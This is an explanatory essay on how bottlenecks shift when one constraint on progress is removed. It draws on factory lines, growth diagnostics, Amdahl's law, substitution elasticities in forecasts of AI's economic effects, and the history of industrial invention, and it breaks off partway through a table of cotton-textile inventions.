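# How Bottlenecks Shift When One Constraint on Technological Progress Is Removed

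## What is a binding constraint, and how can one tell which constraint binds?

Technological progress depends on many inputs and steps. A new drug needs a candidate molecule, clinical trials, a regulator's approval and a factory. A faster computer needs faster processors, as well as memory and software that keep up with them. These rarely all improve at the same time. When one suddenly becomes cheap or fast, the whole process usually speeds up for a while and then settles at a pace set by another step. This limiting step is called a bottleneck. Factory engineers and economists who study growth use the idea, and researchers have more recently used it to try to forecast how artificial intelligence will affect science. Bottlenecks are harder to find than to define, and these groups do not all measure them in the same way.

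### A line with four steps

Suppose a workshop makes bicycles in four steps, one after the other. In an hour it can cut tubes for 100 bicycles, weld 40 frames, paint 60 and assemble 90. The workshop can finish only 40 bicycles an hour, however hard the cutters and painters work, because every frame has to be welded.

| | Cutting | Welding | Painting | Assembly | Bicycles per hour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
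| At the start | 100 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 40 | Welding |
| Double cutting only | 200 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 40 | Welding |
| Double welding only | 100 | 80 | 60 | 90 | 60 | Painting |
| Double welding and painting | 100 | 80 | 120 | 90 | 80 | Welding |

Doubling cutting capacity doesn't raise output and only adds to the pile of tubes waiting to be welded. Doubling welding capacity raises output by half, from 40 to 60, because the painters can't handle more. If the owner then doubles painting capacity as well, output reaches 80 and welding is the limit again, even though its capacity has already doubled.

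**Throughput** is the rate at which a whole process delivers finished results. For a simple line like this, it equals the smallest capacity, min(100, 40, 60, 90) = 40. A **binding constraint** is the input or step that would raise output now if it were relaxed, while more of the others would add little or nothing. A **bottleneck** is whichever step or input currently binds.

The **shadow price** of an input is the extra output that one more unit of it would bring. At the start, capacity to weld one more frame an hour brings one more bicycle an hour, so welding has a shadow price of one bicycle. Cutting, painting and assembly do not bind, so their shadow prices are zero. The teaching note *Shadow Values and Complementary Slackness* explains this general rule. Once welding capacity passes 60, its shadow price drops to zero and that of painting rises to one, although nothing in the paint shop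 has changed. An input's shadow price can also differ from its purchase price, since the welding torches may be the cheapest equipment in the building even when welding is the constraint that binds.

Inputs are **complements** when more of one makes the other more valuable, as extra welding does for painting. They are **substitutes** when more of one can replace the other. If a nearby supplier sells ready-welded frames, the workshop can buy them, and the limit of 40 no longer holds even though the welding station hasn't changed. How much a bottleneck limits output therefore depends on what can replace the scarce input, and at what cost.

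An early version of the idea is now known as the law of the minimum. Carl Sprengel proposed it, and the German chemist Justus von Liebig popularised it in the 1840s. Under this law, a crop's growth is limited by the nutrient that is scarcest relative to the plant's needs. If a field is short of phosphate, adding more potash won't make the crop grow more.

### Goldratt's five steps

Eliyahu Goldratt, an Israeli physicist who became a business consultant, turned the idea into a management method. He set it out in *The Goal* (1984), a novel about a struggling factory that he wrote with Jeff Cox. His theory of constraints starts from the claim that every organisation has at least one constraint, since otherwise it would produce an unlimited amount of whatever it is after. The procedure that made the theory famous was only implicit in the earliest versions of the novel, according to *The Process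 Of Change*, a page of A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints. Later editions spell it out in five steps:

1. Identify the constraint.
2. Decide how to exploit it, meaning how to get the most out of it as it stands.
3. Subordinate everything else to that decision.
4. Elevate the constraint, meaning add capacity to it.
5. If this breaks the constraint, go back to step one, and do not let inertia become the next constraint.

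In the bicycle workshop, exploiting the constraint might mean covering the welders' half-hour lunch break. That takes only a rota and yields 20 more bicycles a day, while covering the painters' lunch yields none. Subordinating means telling the cutters to stop at 40 sets of tubes an hour. If they cut all the 100 they can, 480 surplus sets pile up over an eight-hour shift. The owner buys a second welding station only after taking these two steps. Pretorius, in *Introducing in-between decision points to TOC's five focusing steps*, remarks that managers naturally do the reverse and spend money on the constraint at once. The objections to this are the cost and the fact that a new constraint replaces the old one, so the purchase achieves less than it seems to.

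The warning about inertia can be read in two ways, and Pretorius found support for both in the literature. It may be a warning against complacency, when output has jumped and nobody looks for the next limit. It may also be a warning against keeping rules after the reason for them has gone. While welding is the limit, the painters have a third of their time to spare, so their habit of washing out the spray guns after every few frames doesn't reduce the workshop's output. After the second welding station arrives, the painters' time becomes the limit, and the same habit does reduce output.

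Goldratt came to think that such leftovers were the usual case. *A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints* quotes him as writing that true bottlenecks on the shop floor are very rare, and that one generally finds instead a policy that made sense when it was introduced. This is a consultant's experience and not a count, but it usefully widens the notion of a constraint. A constraint can be a machine, a lack of customers (if the workshop can sell only 50 bicycles an hour, capacity beyond 50 is worthless) or a rule. Pretorius points out that it makes no sense to exploit a bad rule or subordinate other work to it, and that one should simply replace it. The *Guide* mentions an exception for government rules, which an organisation cannot change soon and has to work around much as it would a slow machine.

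Linear programming, the standard mathematics for getting the most out of limited resources, already identifies the scarce resource and the best mix of products, so critics have said Goldratt's ideas are not new. But linear programming takes the list of constraints as given, whereas Goldratt's loop is a procedure for changing that list.

### Why the bottleneck wanders

So far, every step has run at exactly its rated speed. Now suppose the owner has balanced the line so that each of the four steps is equally likely to make 80 or 40 in any hour, independently of the others, and work can't be stored between steps. Each step averages 60. The line makes 80 only when all four steps do, which happens one hour in sixteen, and 40 otherwise, so it averages 42.5.

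It is hard to say which step is the bottleneck here. In any given hour, it is whichever step is performing badly, and in most hours at least two are. If the owner makes one step perfectly reliable at 80, the line's average rises only from 42.5 to 45, whichever step the owner picks. Fixing a second step adds 5, a third adds 10, and the fourth adds 20. An engineer who tested one improvement at a time would conclude that nothing much was holding the line back.

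Storage between the steps reduces these losses, but the bottleneck still moves from step to step. Lawrence and Buss (1994), in *Shifting Production Bottlenecks*, modelled a factory as a network of queues and defined each work centre's bottleneck probability as the long-run share of time in which it has more jobs waiting than any other. They showed that randomness makes shifting bottlenecks inevitable.

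Roser, Nakano and Tanaka (2002), in *Shifting Bottleneck Detection*, measured this in a simulated line of four machines. Parts arrive every 1.25 seconds on average. The third machine needs 1.1 seconds per part and the others need 1 second, and all these times vary at random. They define the bottleneck at any moment as the machine with the longest unbroken spell of activity, because a machine that never pauses is the most likely to be keeping the others waiting. When the spells of two successive bottlenecks overlap, both count. The third machine was a bottleneck 62 per cent of the time, the first 33 per cent, and the second and fourth about 23 per cent each. So the slowest machine was not a bottleneck for more than a third of the run. The first machine was a bottleneck more often than the second and fourth, although all three were equally fast and equally busy. Roser and colleagues attribute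 this to its position, because it has more machines downstream to starve of work.

They add that improving the third machine would raise the line's throughput, but in this simulation that cannot be right over the long run. Parts arrive more slowly than even the third machine can process them, so the line's long-run output equals the rate at which parts arrive. A faster third machine would only shorten the waits. By the definition above, the binding constraint is the supply of parts. People who talk about bottlenecks easily confuse what is causing delays at the moment with what would raise output.

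Lawrence and Buss found that managers can make a bottleneck shift less by adding capacity at the other steps, but that several common reactions to shifting bottlenecks make them shift more. Their *Economic Analysis of Production Bottlenecks* (1995) showed that bottlenecks necessarily arise when a firm minimises its costs, and that balancing production to control them usually loses money. If paint booths are expensive and saws are cheap, it pays to keep the booths busy and let the saws stand idle part of the day.

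### Queues, busy machines and a direct experiment

The usual ways to find a bottleneck in a factory are to look for the longest queue or the busiest machine. *Comparison of Bottleneck Detection Methods for AGV Systems* (Roser, Nakano and Tanaka, 2003) describes a simulated plant where both methods fail. Three driverless carts carry parts between three machines, and the plant makes one part every 80.5 seconds. The busiest machine is active 80 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for each cart, so judging by utilisation would wrongly identify the machine as the bottleneck. Queue lengths don't help, because each storage space holds only one part and is almost always empty.

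Then they sped up each element in turn. Cutting the busiest machine's working time by a third saved one second per part, which was within the noise of the simulation, and speeding up the other two machines saved less. Doubling the speed of the carts saved eleven seconds. The carts were the bottleneck, even though they stood still a third of the time. They travel a fixed route in a fixed order and have to wait for one another.

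The most trustworthy test is to speed up each part in turn and watch the output, because this applies the definition directly. It can mislead when two constraints bind together. If welding and painting in the bicycle workshop both had a capacity of 40, doubling either alone would not raise output, and an observer might wrongly conclude that neither binds. Outside a simulation, it is also seldom possible to double one input while holding everything else fixed.

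### Which constraint binds in an economy?

This problem is acute for economists who advise poor countries. These countries typically lack good schools, roads, banks and courts, and their governments can work on only a few of these at a time. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposed looking for the most binding constraint on growth instead of working through a long list of reforms.

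They describe an economy with many distortions, each of them a gap τ between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the private people who decide on it. A tax on investment is one example. The effect of a small change in distortion j on the welfare u of the average person is

du/dτ_j = −λ_j + Σ_i λ_i · ∂(μ_i^s − μ_i^p)/∂τ_j

Here λ_j is the shadow price of the constraint, meaning the direct welfare gain from a small reduction in the distortion. The sum adds up the side effects on every other distorted activity i, where μ_i^s and μ_i^p are the values that society and private agents place on a little more of that activity. These side effects can cancel the direct gain. If a country protects both steel and cars with tariffs, lowering the steel tariff makes car-making more profitable when the country already makes too many cars. Nobody can work out all these interactions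 in advance, so Hausmann and colleagues advise reducing the distortion with the largest λ, since side effects are least likely to cancel a large direct gain.

The largest distortion does not necessarily have the largest λ. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, but abolishing the tax will have almost no effect if firms see no projects worth borrowing for.

λ is not something a statistician can look up. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, offered a guide to the detective work, which they called a "mindbook" because it suggests how to think about the problem and gives no fixed recipe. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, took four tests from the same three economists' work and applied them to the question of whether a country is short of skills.

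**Is the price high?** A scarce input should be expensive. Brazil and El Salvador both grew slowly around 2000, and both had low savings and little schooling. Hausmann and colleagues compared prices in the two countries. Brazil's overnight interest rate, after inflation, was above 30 per cent in 1998, and the country had borrowed abroad until lenders became alarmed. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates among the Latin American countries they compared, and its banks had so much spare money that they were lending it to firms in neighbouring countries. The extra earnings from education were about the highest in the region in Brazil and below average in El Salvador. More saving would therefore have helped Brazil, but there would have been no demand for it in El Salvador.

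Economists usually estimate the price of skills with a Mincer regression, which relates the logarithm of people's earnings to their years of schooling and experience. The coefficient on schooling gives the percentage by which one more year raises pay, typically 5 to 8 per cent. But a price reflects scarcity only if the market is free to set it. Where a government caps interest rates or subsidises electricity, the official price stays low however severe the shortage. A high price can also have causes other than a shortage. If graduates earn a large premium but many are out of work, Santos and Hani suspect poor teaching, or people stuck in the wrong jobs.

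One test of whether an input is the binding constraint is whether output responds when the input becomes more plentiful. In El Salvador, money sent home by emigrants rose dramatically, but domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not change, which is consistent with savings not being the limit. Schooling expanded greatly in both Ghana and Thailand after 1970, but income grew rapidly only in Thailand. In Chiapas, the poorest state of Mexico, the schooling gap with the rest of the country narrowed from 3.2 years for people born in 1965 to 2.2 years for those born in 1987, but wages there fell further behind between 1990 and 2010, by 35 per cent in agriculture.

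These comparisons are only suggestive. Thailand's boom coincided with a wave of Japanese factory investment, and new schooling takes a decade or two to reach the workforce. It is also unclear whether skills became more plentiful. Santos and Hani cite a study which found that in six of ten developing countries, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences unaided. More years in a classroom did not ease a shortage of skills there, so the lack of growth is little evidence of what more skill would have done.

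**Are people working around the shortage?** Firms that cannot hire skilled workers may train their own or bring them in from abroad. In Panama in 2010, firms paid foreign workers 47 per cent more than Panamanians of similar schooling, experience and occupation. A workaround alone is weak evidence of a shortage, however. In Ecuador 74 per cent of firms offered formal training, the third-highest share in the world, yet fewer than 5 per cent named an inadequately educated workforce as a major obstacle. In Chile fewer firms offered training (58 per cent), but 22 per cent named an inadequately educated workforce as their biggest obstacle. Of the two, only Chile's figures suggest a real shortage. Such surveys also miss the firms that never started because the shortage was too severe.

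**Which activities thrive?** This test infers the binding constraint from which industries an economy has and which it lacks. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner compared an economy to a desert, where the presence of camels and absence of hippos suggests that water is scarce. If skills are the binding constraint, industries that need little skill should do well, and those that need a lot should be small or missing. South Africa's exports fit this pattern, leaning towards industries that use much capital and little skill. But apartheid governments kept most Black South Africans in second-class schools and also subsidised capital, and either policy could have produced the same mix of industries. The test shows what an economy has adapted to, which may be a constraint that has since eased.

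Each of these signals has other possible causes, so a diagnosis depends on several of them agreeing and on rival constraints failing the same tests. Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, objects that the method seldom yields priorities in practice, because an analyst can show almost any issue to be a major constraint in some context. That is a fair complaint about studies that examine one input at a time. Santos and Hani in effect accept the point when they insist that skills can bind only relative to the other inputs. Even the original paper is less convincing where it has no price to use as evidence. It concludes that El Salvador's constraint is a lack of new business ideas chiefly by ruling out taxes, courts, ports and other candidates, and that conclusion could be wrong if the real constraint was never on the list.

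A correct diagnosis can also go out of date, often because of success. Panama had loosened its rules on hiring foreigners from 2006, which fed a boom, and the high premium of 2010 was a sign that skills had run short again. The Dominican Republic is the starker case in Hausmann and colleagues' paper. After modest reforms in the early 1990s, it grew fast for a decade despite weak institutions. Tourist resorts supplied their own security and infrastructure, and export factories operated under special rules, so neither needed much from the state. The banks grew with the economy and were influential enough to block regulation. When tourism stopped abruptly after September 2001, a Ponzi scheme in the banking system came to light, and the rescue added losses worth more than 20 per cent of national income to the public debt. Bank supervision had been poor throughout the boom, but it became the binding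 constraint only once the banking system was large.

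## How much is gained when one constraint is removed?

In the bicycle workshop, simple arithmetic showed how much output would rise without the binding constraint, because every step had a known capacity. Most laboratories and economies don't have a list of these capacities, but people often know what share of the time or money each step takes, and that share gives a first estimate of the gain.

### Amdahl's law

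Suppose a study takes a researcher 30 hours, including 10 hours of writing code. If a machine writes the code instantly, the study still takes 20 hours. The researcher can now finish three studies in the time that two used to take, and this 1.5-fold speedup is the most that faster coding can provide.

In symbols, let the whole job take one unit of time, and let s be the share that goes to the step that gets faster. If that step becomes N times as fast, the job takes (1 − s) + s/N, so

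speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/N)

As N grows, s/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − s). This is Amdahl's law.

| Share s of the time | Step 10 times as fast | Step 100 times as fast | Step infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| One half | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

When the step takes a third of the time, a tenfold improvement brings most of the possible gain. When it takes 90 per cent of the time, the same improvement brings only about half of the possible gain, and the unchanged part of the work then takes up more than half of the total time. The share s is measured in time, not in number of tasks. If one task out of ten takes half the time, a machine that takes over the other nine can at most double the speed.

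Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the argument in a short paper without equations, and others later expressed it mathematically. Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers from many processors working side by side. For about ten years, he wrote, 40 per cent of the instructions that computers executed had been housekeeping, meaning the management of data, and this work apparently had to run in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit parallel machines to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

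Amdahl did not think such limits were permanent. He wrote that engineers had got past each earlier obstacle, even though it was hard to foresee how: "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks."

### When one task can partly replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that the job needs a fixed amount of every step. Often people can use more of what is cheap and less of what is scarce. A car maker with cheap computing can simulate more crashes and wreck fewer cars. Economists describe such cases with the constant-elasticity production function:

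Y = (Σ α_i · Y_i^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, Y_i is the amount of task i done, and the weights α_i reflect how much each task matters. The **elasticity of substitution**, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between tasks. If one task's price falls by 1 per cent relative to another's, buyers use about σ per cent more of it relative to the other.

The formula looks forbidding, but it is only a way of taking averages. Charles Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2011, points out that statisticians know it as the power mean. Take two equally weighted tasks that both start at 1, so that output is also 1, and let one of them grow:

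| σ | Output is the tasks' | Output when one task reaches 100 | Output when it grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minimum | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | harmonic mean | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | geometric mean | 10 | no ceiling |
| Infinite | arithmetic mean | 50.5 | no ceiling |

When σ is below 1, the task that stayed at 1 limits how high output can go, but when σ is 1 or higher, enough of the growing task can make up for any shortage of the other.

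### Two formulas for the gain

To find the ceiling, raise both sides of the production function to the power ρ, which turns it into a plain sum: Y^ρ = Σ α_i · Y_i^ρ. In a competitive market, each term's share of this sum equals that task's **expenditure share**, s, the fraction of total cost that goes to it. Now let one task become free and unlimited. With σ below 1 the exponent ρ is negative, so the free task's term falls to zero, and the other terms still add up to 1 − s of the old total. Output to the power ρ has therefore changed by a factor of 1 − s, and output itself by

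gain with inputs fixed = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

This is the version that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, derive in their study of automation and growth. It leaves idle the people and money that used to go to the free task. Suppose they move to the remaining tasks instead. Those tasks used to get 1 − s of the budget and now get all of it, so each of them can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and output grows by the same factor again. Multiplying the two effects gives

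gain with reallocation = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

Benjamin Jones proves this second result for a research budget in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In each cell of the table, the left figure is the gain with inputs fixed and the right figure is the gain with inputs reallocated.

| Share s | σ = 0 | σ = ¼ | σ = ½ | σ = ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1 / 1.5 | 1.14 / 1.72 | 1.5 / 2.25 | 3.38 / 5.06 |
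| One half | 1 / 2 | 1.26 / 2.52 | 2 / 4 | 8 / 16 |
| 90 per cent | 1 / 10 | 2.15 / 21.5 | 10 / 100 | 1,000 / 10,000 |

At σ = 0 with inputs fixed, there is no gain, just as faster cutting only added to the pile of tubes in the bicycle workshop. When inputs can be reallocated, the σ = 0 column matches Amdahl's law exactly. The reallocated input is the processor's time, since a processor that finishes one part of a program early moves on to the next.

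Benjamin Jones instead describes Amdahl's law as a harmonic mean of speeds, and offers this as a hint that σ is one half. That value matches Amdahl's law when inputs are fixed, because the formula for σ = ½ also reduces to 1/(1 − s). But his own model moves the freed money, so σ = ½ gives 2.25 for a share of one third, while Amdahl's law gives 1.5. Anyone who borrows a value of σ from one setting has to check which of the two formulas it belongs to.

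As σ approaches 1, both exponents grow without limit and the ceiling disappears, but growth can still be slow. At σ = 1, a task with a one-third share has to become a thousand times more plentiful to raise output tenfold.

Much therefore depends on σ, which economists have estimated only indirectly. Most studies measure how easily machines in general replace labour. The March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper cites a survey of such studies with a mean estimate of 0.3, as well as individual studies with estimates from 0.4 to 0.7. When machines are cheap, firms can also give them whole new tasks, which makes machines and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. For this reason, Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper bounds on σ. Their January slides used 0.5, and the March version uses 0.3.

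### Weak links

A **weak link** is an essential task that caps total output however well the other tasks are done. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) bases its model on this idea. It is named after the simple rubber seals that malfunctioned in cold weather and caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. In the model, a product needs n tasks, and q is the fraction of the product's value that survives a given worker's attempt at one of them. Expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together.

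With ten tasks at q = 0.95, the product keeps 60 per cent of its full value on average. Perfecting five of the tasks raises that to 77 per cent. If the tenth task has a q of 0.5, the product still loses half its value when the other nine are perfect. Adding workers does not help, because Kremer assumes that two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one. A skilled worker is worth most to a firm whose other workers are also skilled, so in the model skilled people end up working together. Kremer used this to explain why small differences in skill between countries could accompany very large differences in income.

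Charles Jones treats Kremer's theory as the extreme case in which inputs cannot replace one another at all, and uses the constant-elasticity function to let the degree of substitution vary. He found that complementarity often mattered less than one might expect, because producers find ways around a poor input. His more recent essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), applies the idea of complementarity to computers. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which ones to invert.

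### Why the scarce task takes a growing share of spending

When a task gets cheaper, people buy more of it at a lower price, and σ determines whether its share of total spending rises or falls. When σ is below 1, the share falls because the drop in price outweighs the increase in quantity. With σ = ½, the two equal tasks from before each start with half of all spending, but once one becomes a hundred times as plentiful, it receives 1 per cent and the other receives 99 per cent. If σ were 1, each would still receive half.

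William Baumol described the same pattern for whole industries in 1967. A barber gives about as many haircuts in a day as a century ago, while a factory worker makes far more goods. Barbers' pay still has to keep up with factory pay, or few people would cut hair, so haircuts become more expensive relative to goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If people keep wanting both, a growing share of their spending goes to haircuts, teaching, nursing and other work whose productivity rises slowly.

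Computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, according to Jones and Tonetti, even though computing power grew rapidly. They interpret the decline as the result of a σ below 1. The earlier rise is harder to explain this way, since computing was getting cheaper then too. One likely reason is that firms were giving computers new tasks, which raises their share while falling prices lower it.

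As a task's share of spending falls, the gain from improving it further also shrinks. For a small improvement, the percentage rise in output is roughly the task's share of spending, s, times the percentage improvement, so s plays the same role as the shadow price in the workshop. Once a task is very cheap, making it even cheaper adds almost nothing to output.

### Infinite software

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy, and Charles Jones said in a talk in May 2026 that if it became free and unlimited, Americans would be just 2 per cent richer. The fixed-inputs formula gives this figure at σ = ½, and 0.9 per cent at the later value of 0.3. If the programmers and their budgets move to other work, the gains are 4.1 and 2.9 per cent respectively. The exact gain is uncertain but small throughout this range. Even at σ = 1, where there is no ceiling, software would have to become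 about a million billion times more plentiful to double output.

The 2 per cent measures what extra software would add, which can be small even though software is so useful. In the model, every task is essential when σ is below 1, so losing all software would reduce output to zero.

A better objection is that 2 per cent is what the country spends on software now. Programs that could also do the work of accountants and lawyers would replace spending far outside the software industry, so s would be much larger and the choice between the two formulas would matter a great deal. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports Jones's calculation that GDP would rise by 19 per cent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, taken as half of the economy's inputs. The fixed-inputs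 formula gives that result for a σ of about 0.2, and it assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work add nothing to output afterwards. If they moved to the remaining tasks without any loss, the same σ would multiply GDP by 2.4.

A realistic figure lies somewhere between, because lawyers need time to retrain as electricians and the supply of land is fixed. The larger figure is more defensible for a single laboratory, which can spend the money it saves on other inputs. Research is only about 3 per cent of the economy, so Benjamin Jones treats the prices of those inputs as given.

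### Gustafson's reply

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups that Amdahl's law seemed to rule out. A group at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran three programs on 1,024 processors, simulating stresses in a beam, surface waves and an unstable fluid flow. Between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the running time went on work that could not be divided among the processors. Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of between 112 and 201 for those shares, but the programs achieved 1,016 to 1,021.

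Gustafson explained that people hardly ever run the same problem on a bigger machine. They keep the running time about the same and enlarge the problem, for instance by using a finer grid. Nearly all the extra work falls on the part that the processors can share, while loading the program and starting it up take as long as before. If s′ is the unshared part of the time on the parallel machine, a single processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)N to do the enlarged job, so

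scaled speedup = N − (N − 1)s′

For 1,024 processors and an s′ of 0.4 per cent, that is 1,020.

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that the two laws are identical, and a calculation supports this. On the enlarged problem, a single processor would spend only about 0.0004 per cent of its time on the unshared part. With that share, Amdahl's formula again gives a speedup of 1,020. Gustafson had shown that the share changes when people use the new capacity to attempt something bigger, not that the arithmetic was wrong.

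His reply therefore applies where a bigger problem is worth solving. A weather service with an hour to produce a forecast can always use a finer grid, but a payroll office has a fixed number of people to pay, so Amdahl's limit applies in full. The extra work must also fall mainly on the step that has become faster. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) notes that scaled speedup escapes Amdahl's limit if each processor communicates only with its immediate neighbours, because communication then grows no faster than computation. If every larger simulation also needed more laboratory experiments to check it, the experiments would soon become the bottleneck.

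Even when these conditions hold, the speedup measures only the work done, not the value of the answer. Doubling the resolution of a three-dimensional simulation requires eight times as many grid points and usually twice as many time steps, so it usually takes sixteen times the work. With a thousand times the computing power, the grid can be less than six times finer, and the forecast does not necessarily improve by the same factor.

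### What the formulas hold fixed

Every formula here assumes a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti do this deliberately, because when tasks are complements, a new task is one more possible weak link, and adding one to their model could easily lower output. They instead treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This approach suits farming better than it suits new work created by removing a constraint. If a machine produces a thousand candidate results a day, somebody has to check which are right, and the original shares don't include that checking. The true gain is then smaller than the formula's estimate. It is larger than the estimate if removing the constraint makes some other task unnecessary.

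The formulas also use the shares from before the change and hold σ constant, but substitution takes time. When petrol becomes expensive, drivers can do little about it in a week, but over ten years they can move house or buy electric cars, so a σ measured over weeks will understate how much substitution is possible over decades. A scarce task's high price also gives inventors a reason to look for ways around it, and the formulas leave out their efforts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' growth forecasts to how seriously economists take weak links. Small changes in σ are enough to produce such a gap. For a task with a one-third share, raising σ from one half to three quarters increases the gain with reallocation from 2.25 to about 5.

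## Did removing one bottleneck create the next in earlier industries?

Improving a bottleneck pays better than improving any other step, so one would expect inventors to fix it and thereby expose the next. Histories of industry describe many such sequences, the most famous of them in eighteenth-century English cotton. Historians have since checked that story against patents, account books and cloth samples, and the evidence supports some parts much better than others.

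### Why inventors work on one problem and not another

By the 1960s, economists had realised that a popular explanation of labour-saving machines was weak, because a firm gains as much from saving a pound on coal as from saving a pound on wages. In *The Direction of Technological Change*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1969) argued that because firms always want to save money, that wish cannot explain why a particular invention came next, or why it came when it did.

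Rosenberg looked for the explanation in the machinery. Most managers need results soon and have to use the plant they own, so they work on its most restrictive constraint. Where machines depend closely on one another, that constraint is usually obvious. When a carmaker fits a more powerful engine, for example, its engineers know that the brakes have to improve. Rosenberg called such chains **compulsive sequences**. One component improves, but nobody can use the improvement fully until another component catches up, so skilled people turn to that one.

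High-speed steel is his most detailed example. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, and the faster it spins, the hotter the tool gets. Older tool steels stayed hard only up to about 350°F (180°C). Frederick Taylor and his associates developed an alloy containing tungsten, chromium and vanadium that stayed hard up to about 1,100°F (590°C). At the Paris Exposition of 1900, their lathe made heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, four or five times the previous maximum of 18 to 22.

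A factory owner could not get this gain just by buying the new tools, because the old lathes could neither run that fast nor withstand the forces. Over the next decade, manufacturers gave their lathes heavier beds, stronger feed mechanisms and wider drive belts. To set the speed, they replaced stepped pulleys with gears that the operator shifted by a lever. The redesigned machines could also do jobs unrelated to the original problem. In milling machines, which use rotating cutters, the limit was instead the cutters, which gave out before the machine reached full power. A redesigned cutter removed 50 per cent more metal per horsepower.

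A smaller case comes from the bicycle craze of the early 1890s, when manufacturers began to shape the outside of wheel hubs with forming tools previously used on soft metals. Drilling out the inside then took longer than shaping the outside. Drilling caught up with the help of the oil-tube drill, which carried oil to the cutting point to cool it and clear away the chips. Gunmakers already had this drill, so the bottleneck led bicycle makers to borrow a tool rather than invent one.

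Sometimes the solution to a bottleneck had to come from another trade. James Watt's steam engine needed a piston that fitted its cylinder closely, which had mattered much less in the older Newcomen engine, and he could find nobody to bore a cylinder accurately enough. For his first engine he had a tin cylinder hammered against a block of hardwood, and he stuffed the gaps with felt, paper and oiled rags. The engine became commercially practical only in the 1770s, with John Wilkinson's boring mill. A country without that machining skill would have had the same problem and no way to solve it. Rosenberg suggested that a machine-building industry able to meet such demands was the key to successful industrialisation.

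### Reverse salients

The historian Thomas Hughes described a related pattern in *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electrification. He called a component that has fallen behind the rest of a growing system a **reverse salient**, after a backward bulge in an army's advancing front line.

In Thomas Edison's electric system, the lagging part was distribution. His stations supplied direct current at about 110 volts, which suited the lamps but wasted power in the wires. If a station sends power P at voltage V through a wire of resistance R, the share it loses as heat is

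share lost = P·R / V²

Resistance grows with a wire's length, so supplying distant customers with direct current required thick, expensive copper wires, and customers more than about a mile away were not worth serving. Edison tried different arrangements of generators, storage batteries, and a three-wire system. The third wire let him double the voltage between the outer two while each lamp still received the old voltage, which saved a great deal of copper. This extended the reach of direct current, but it was alternating current that solved the problem, because a transformer can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again at the other end. When the voltage is ten times higher, the same wire loses a hundredth as much power while delivering the same amount.

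A reverse salient differs slightly from a bottleneck because it also depends on what the builders are trying to achieve. Low-voltage current served a dense city district well, and its short reach mattered only to a company that wanted to supply a whole region. Hughes's term also covers organisations and laws. Later writers have applied it to the bodies that manage music copyright, which held back music on mobile phones in Japan and Korea.

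The electrical case also shows that engineers can correctly identify the lagging part and still work on the wrong remedy. Edison made sensible improvements to his direct-current system, which was about to lose to alternating current. Even after power could be sent over long distances, factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

### The cotton story

To make cotton cloth by hand, workers combed the raw cotton with wire-toothed cards, drew it into a loose rope called a roving, spun the roving into yarn and wove the yarn on a loom. On the looms Crawford (2018) describes, foot pedals lifted some of the lengthwise threads (the warp), and the weaver passed a shuttle carrying the crosswise thread (the weft) through the gap. John Kay's flying shuttle ran on wheels, and the weaver sent it from side to side by jerking a cord.

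It took four to eight spinners to supply one handloom weaver, according to CCCOnline's textbook *Textile Manufacturing*. In the usual story, the flying shuttle doubled a weaver's output, so each weaver needed eight to sixteen spinners. The resulting yarn shortage led to spinning machines, which produced more yarn than weavers could use, and that surplus led to the power loom.

| Invention | Date | Supposed cause | Use in cotton |
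|---|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle (John Kay) | 1733 | Slow weaving | Little before the mid-1760s |
| Spinning jenny (James Hargreaves) | Mid-1760s | Shortage of yarn | About 8,000 in Lancashire by 1784, on Arkwright's estimate |
| Water frame (Richard Arkwright) | 1769 | Shortage of yarn | Rapidly replacing linen warps by the 1780s |
| Spinning mule (Samuel Crompton) | 1779 | Shortage of yarn | Spreading fast in the late 1780s |
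| Power loom (Edmund Cartwright) | 1785 | Surplus of yarn | Commercially successful only after 1822 |

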